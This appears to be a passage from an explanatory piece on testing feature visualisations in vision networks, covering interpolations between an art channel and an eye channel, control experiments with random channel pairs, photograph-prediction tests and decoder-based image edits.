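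The activations are necessary because an image can look like a mixture without being one. In Bladon and Bent's experiment, the image for an early visual area called V3 activated the neighbouring area V4 more than V3 itself (0.251 compared with 0.179). They published the predicted activation of all seven areas for each of their main images, along with a baseline from random noise. A similar table for an interpolation row would show whether the eye channel was active at $t = 0.25$.

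#### The two controls

If people describe the pixel fade and the intermediate image in the same way, we can't learn from their description how the network combines the features. Similarly, if the fade activates both channels almost as strongly as the intermediate image does, the optimisation has added little to the two end images.

To make the random pairs, the researcher could keep the art channel and replace the eye channel with each of 20 others from the same layer. If ovals appear with most of them, the eye channel isn't responsible. The ovals might come from the art channel, which could respond to ovals whenever another objective disturbs its usual pattern, or from the way the program makes images. Repeating this with the eye channel fixed and the art channel replaced would test whether the art channel is responsible.

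Random pairs also show how easily people find meaning in a mixture. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seemed meaningful too. If people can confidently name 60% of the intermediate images from random pairs, being able to name one from a chosen pair is hardly evidence of anything.

#### Predicting photographs

The last part of the test could follow the experiment by Gu and colleagues. They randomly selected 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and vision model. For each feature, they chose five pairs of photographs that had not been used to explain it. The photographs in a pair were similar overall but differed sharply in how much they activated the feature. This makes it harder to choose the right photograph just by noticing that the other shows something unrelated.

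A few changes are necessary for two channels. The weighted sum is a poor thing to predict, because a photograph can have a high score by activating only one channel. Take three photographs, with activations as shares of each channel's maximum:

| Photograph | Art channel | Eye channel | Weighted sum at $t = 0.5$ | Smaller activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
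| C | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Photographs A, B and C all have the same weighted sum, but only A activates both channels well. A better question would be which photograph in a pair, such as A and B or A and C, has the higher activation in its weaker channel.

The description also has to be compared with a simpler one based only on the two ends. Anyone who has seen just the ends could predict that a photograph with both an art pattern and an eye will activate both channels. If "round shapes with a dark centre" predicts no better than "an art pattern and an eye", we have learned nothing new from the intermediate image. A description written for another pair of channels would also be worth including, to measure how often people are right for irrelevant reasons, as Colin and colleagues did with their uninformative images.

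Detecting a small difference in accuracy between two descriptions takes many predictions. If one description is right 65% of the time and the other 60%, each needs about 750 independent predictions before the difference is twice its standard error. Gu and colleagues had 5,000 predictions in each setting because they combined 1,000 features. Combining many interpolation rows in the same way would show whether intermediate images are useful in general, but not whether a particular description is right.

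An automated evaluator would make it practical to measure how interpretable the direction at $t = 0.5$ is for every pair of channels in a layer. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel define a unit broadly enough to include weighted combinations of channels, so their score could in principle apply to these directions. Researchers would still have to check some results with people, because the score has only been compared with human judgements of single units.

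The results of Gu and colleagues also suggest showing the evaluator photographs that hardly activate the feature. Adding these to strongly activating photographs increased accuracy in all eight settings, by between 1.7 and 6.9 percentage points. For two channels, the most useful contrast would probably be with photographs that activate only one of them.

If too few photographs activate both channels, the researcher could edit some. Gu and colleagues changed a feature's activation inside the vision model, then used a decoder, a network that turns activations back into a picture, to see the effect. In one example, raising a feature turned a bird's pale tail feathers bright white, which ruled out other explanations, such as the tail's position. Adding the edited pictures to the photographs improved the predictions in seven of the eight settings, by up to 1.8 points.

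To study the ovals this way, a researcher would take a photograph of an art pattern, raise the eye channel and see whether round shapes appear. This requires a decoder for the network, and the decoder can introduce its own errors. When Gu and colleagues ran their edited pictures back through the vision model, features of individual patches had moved in the intended direction only 64% of the time. The researcher should therefore measure both channels again in the edited picture before treating any round shapes as evidence.
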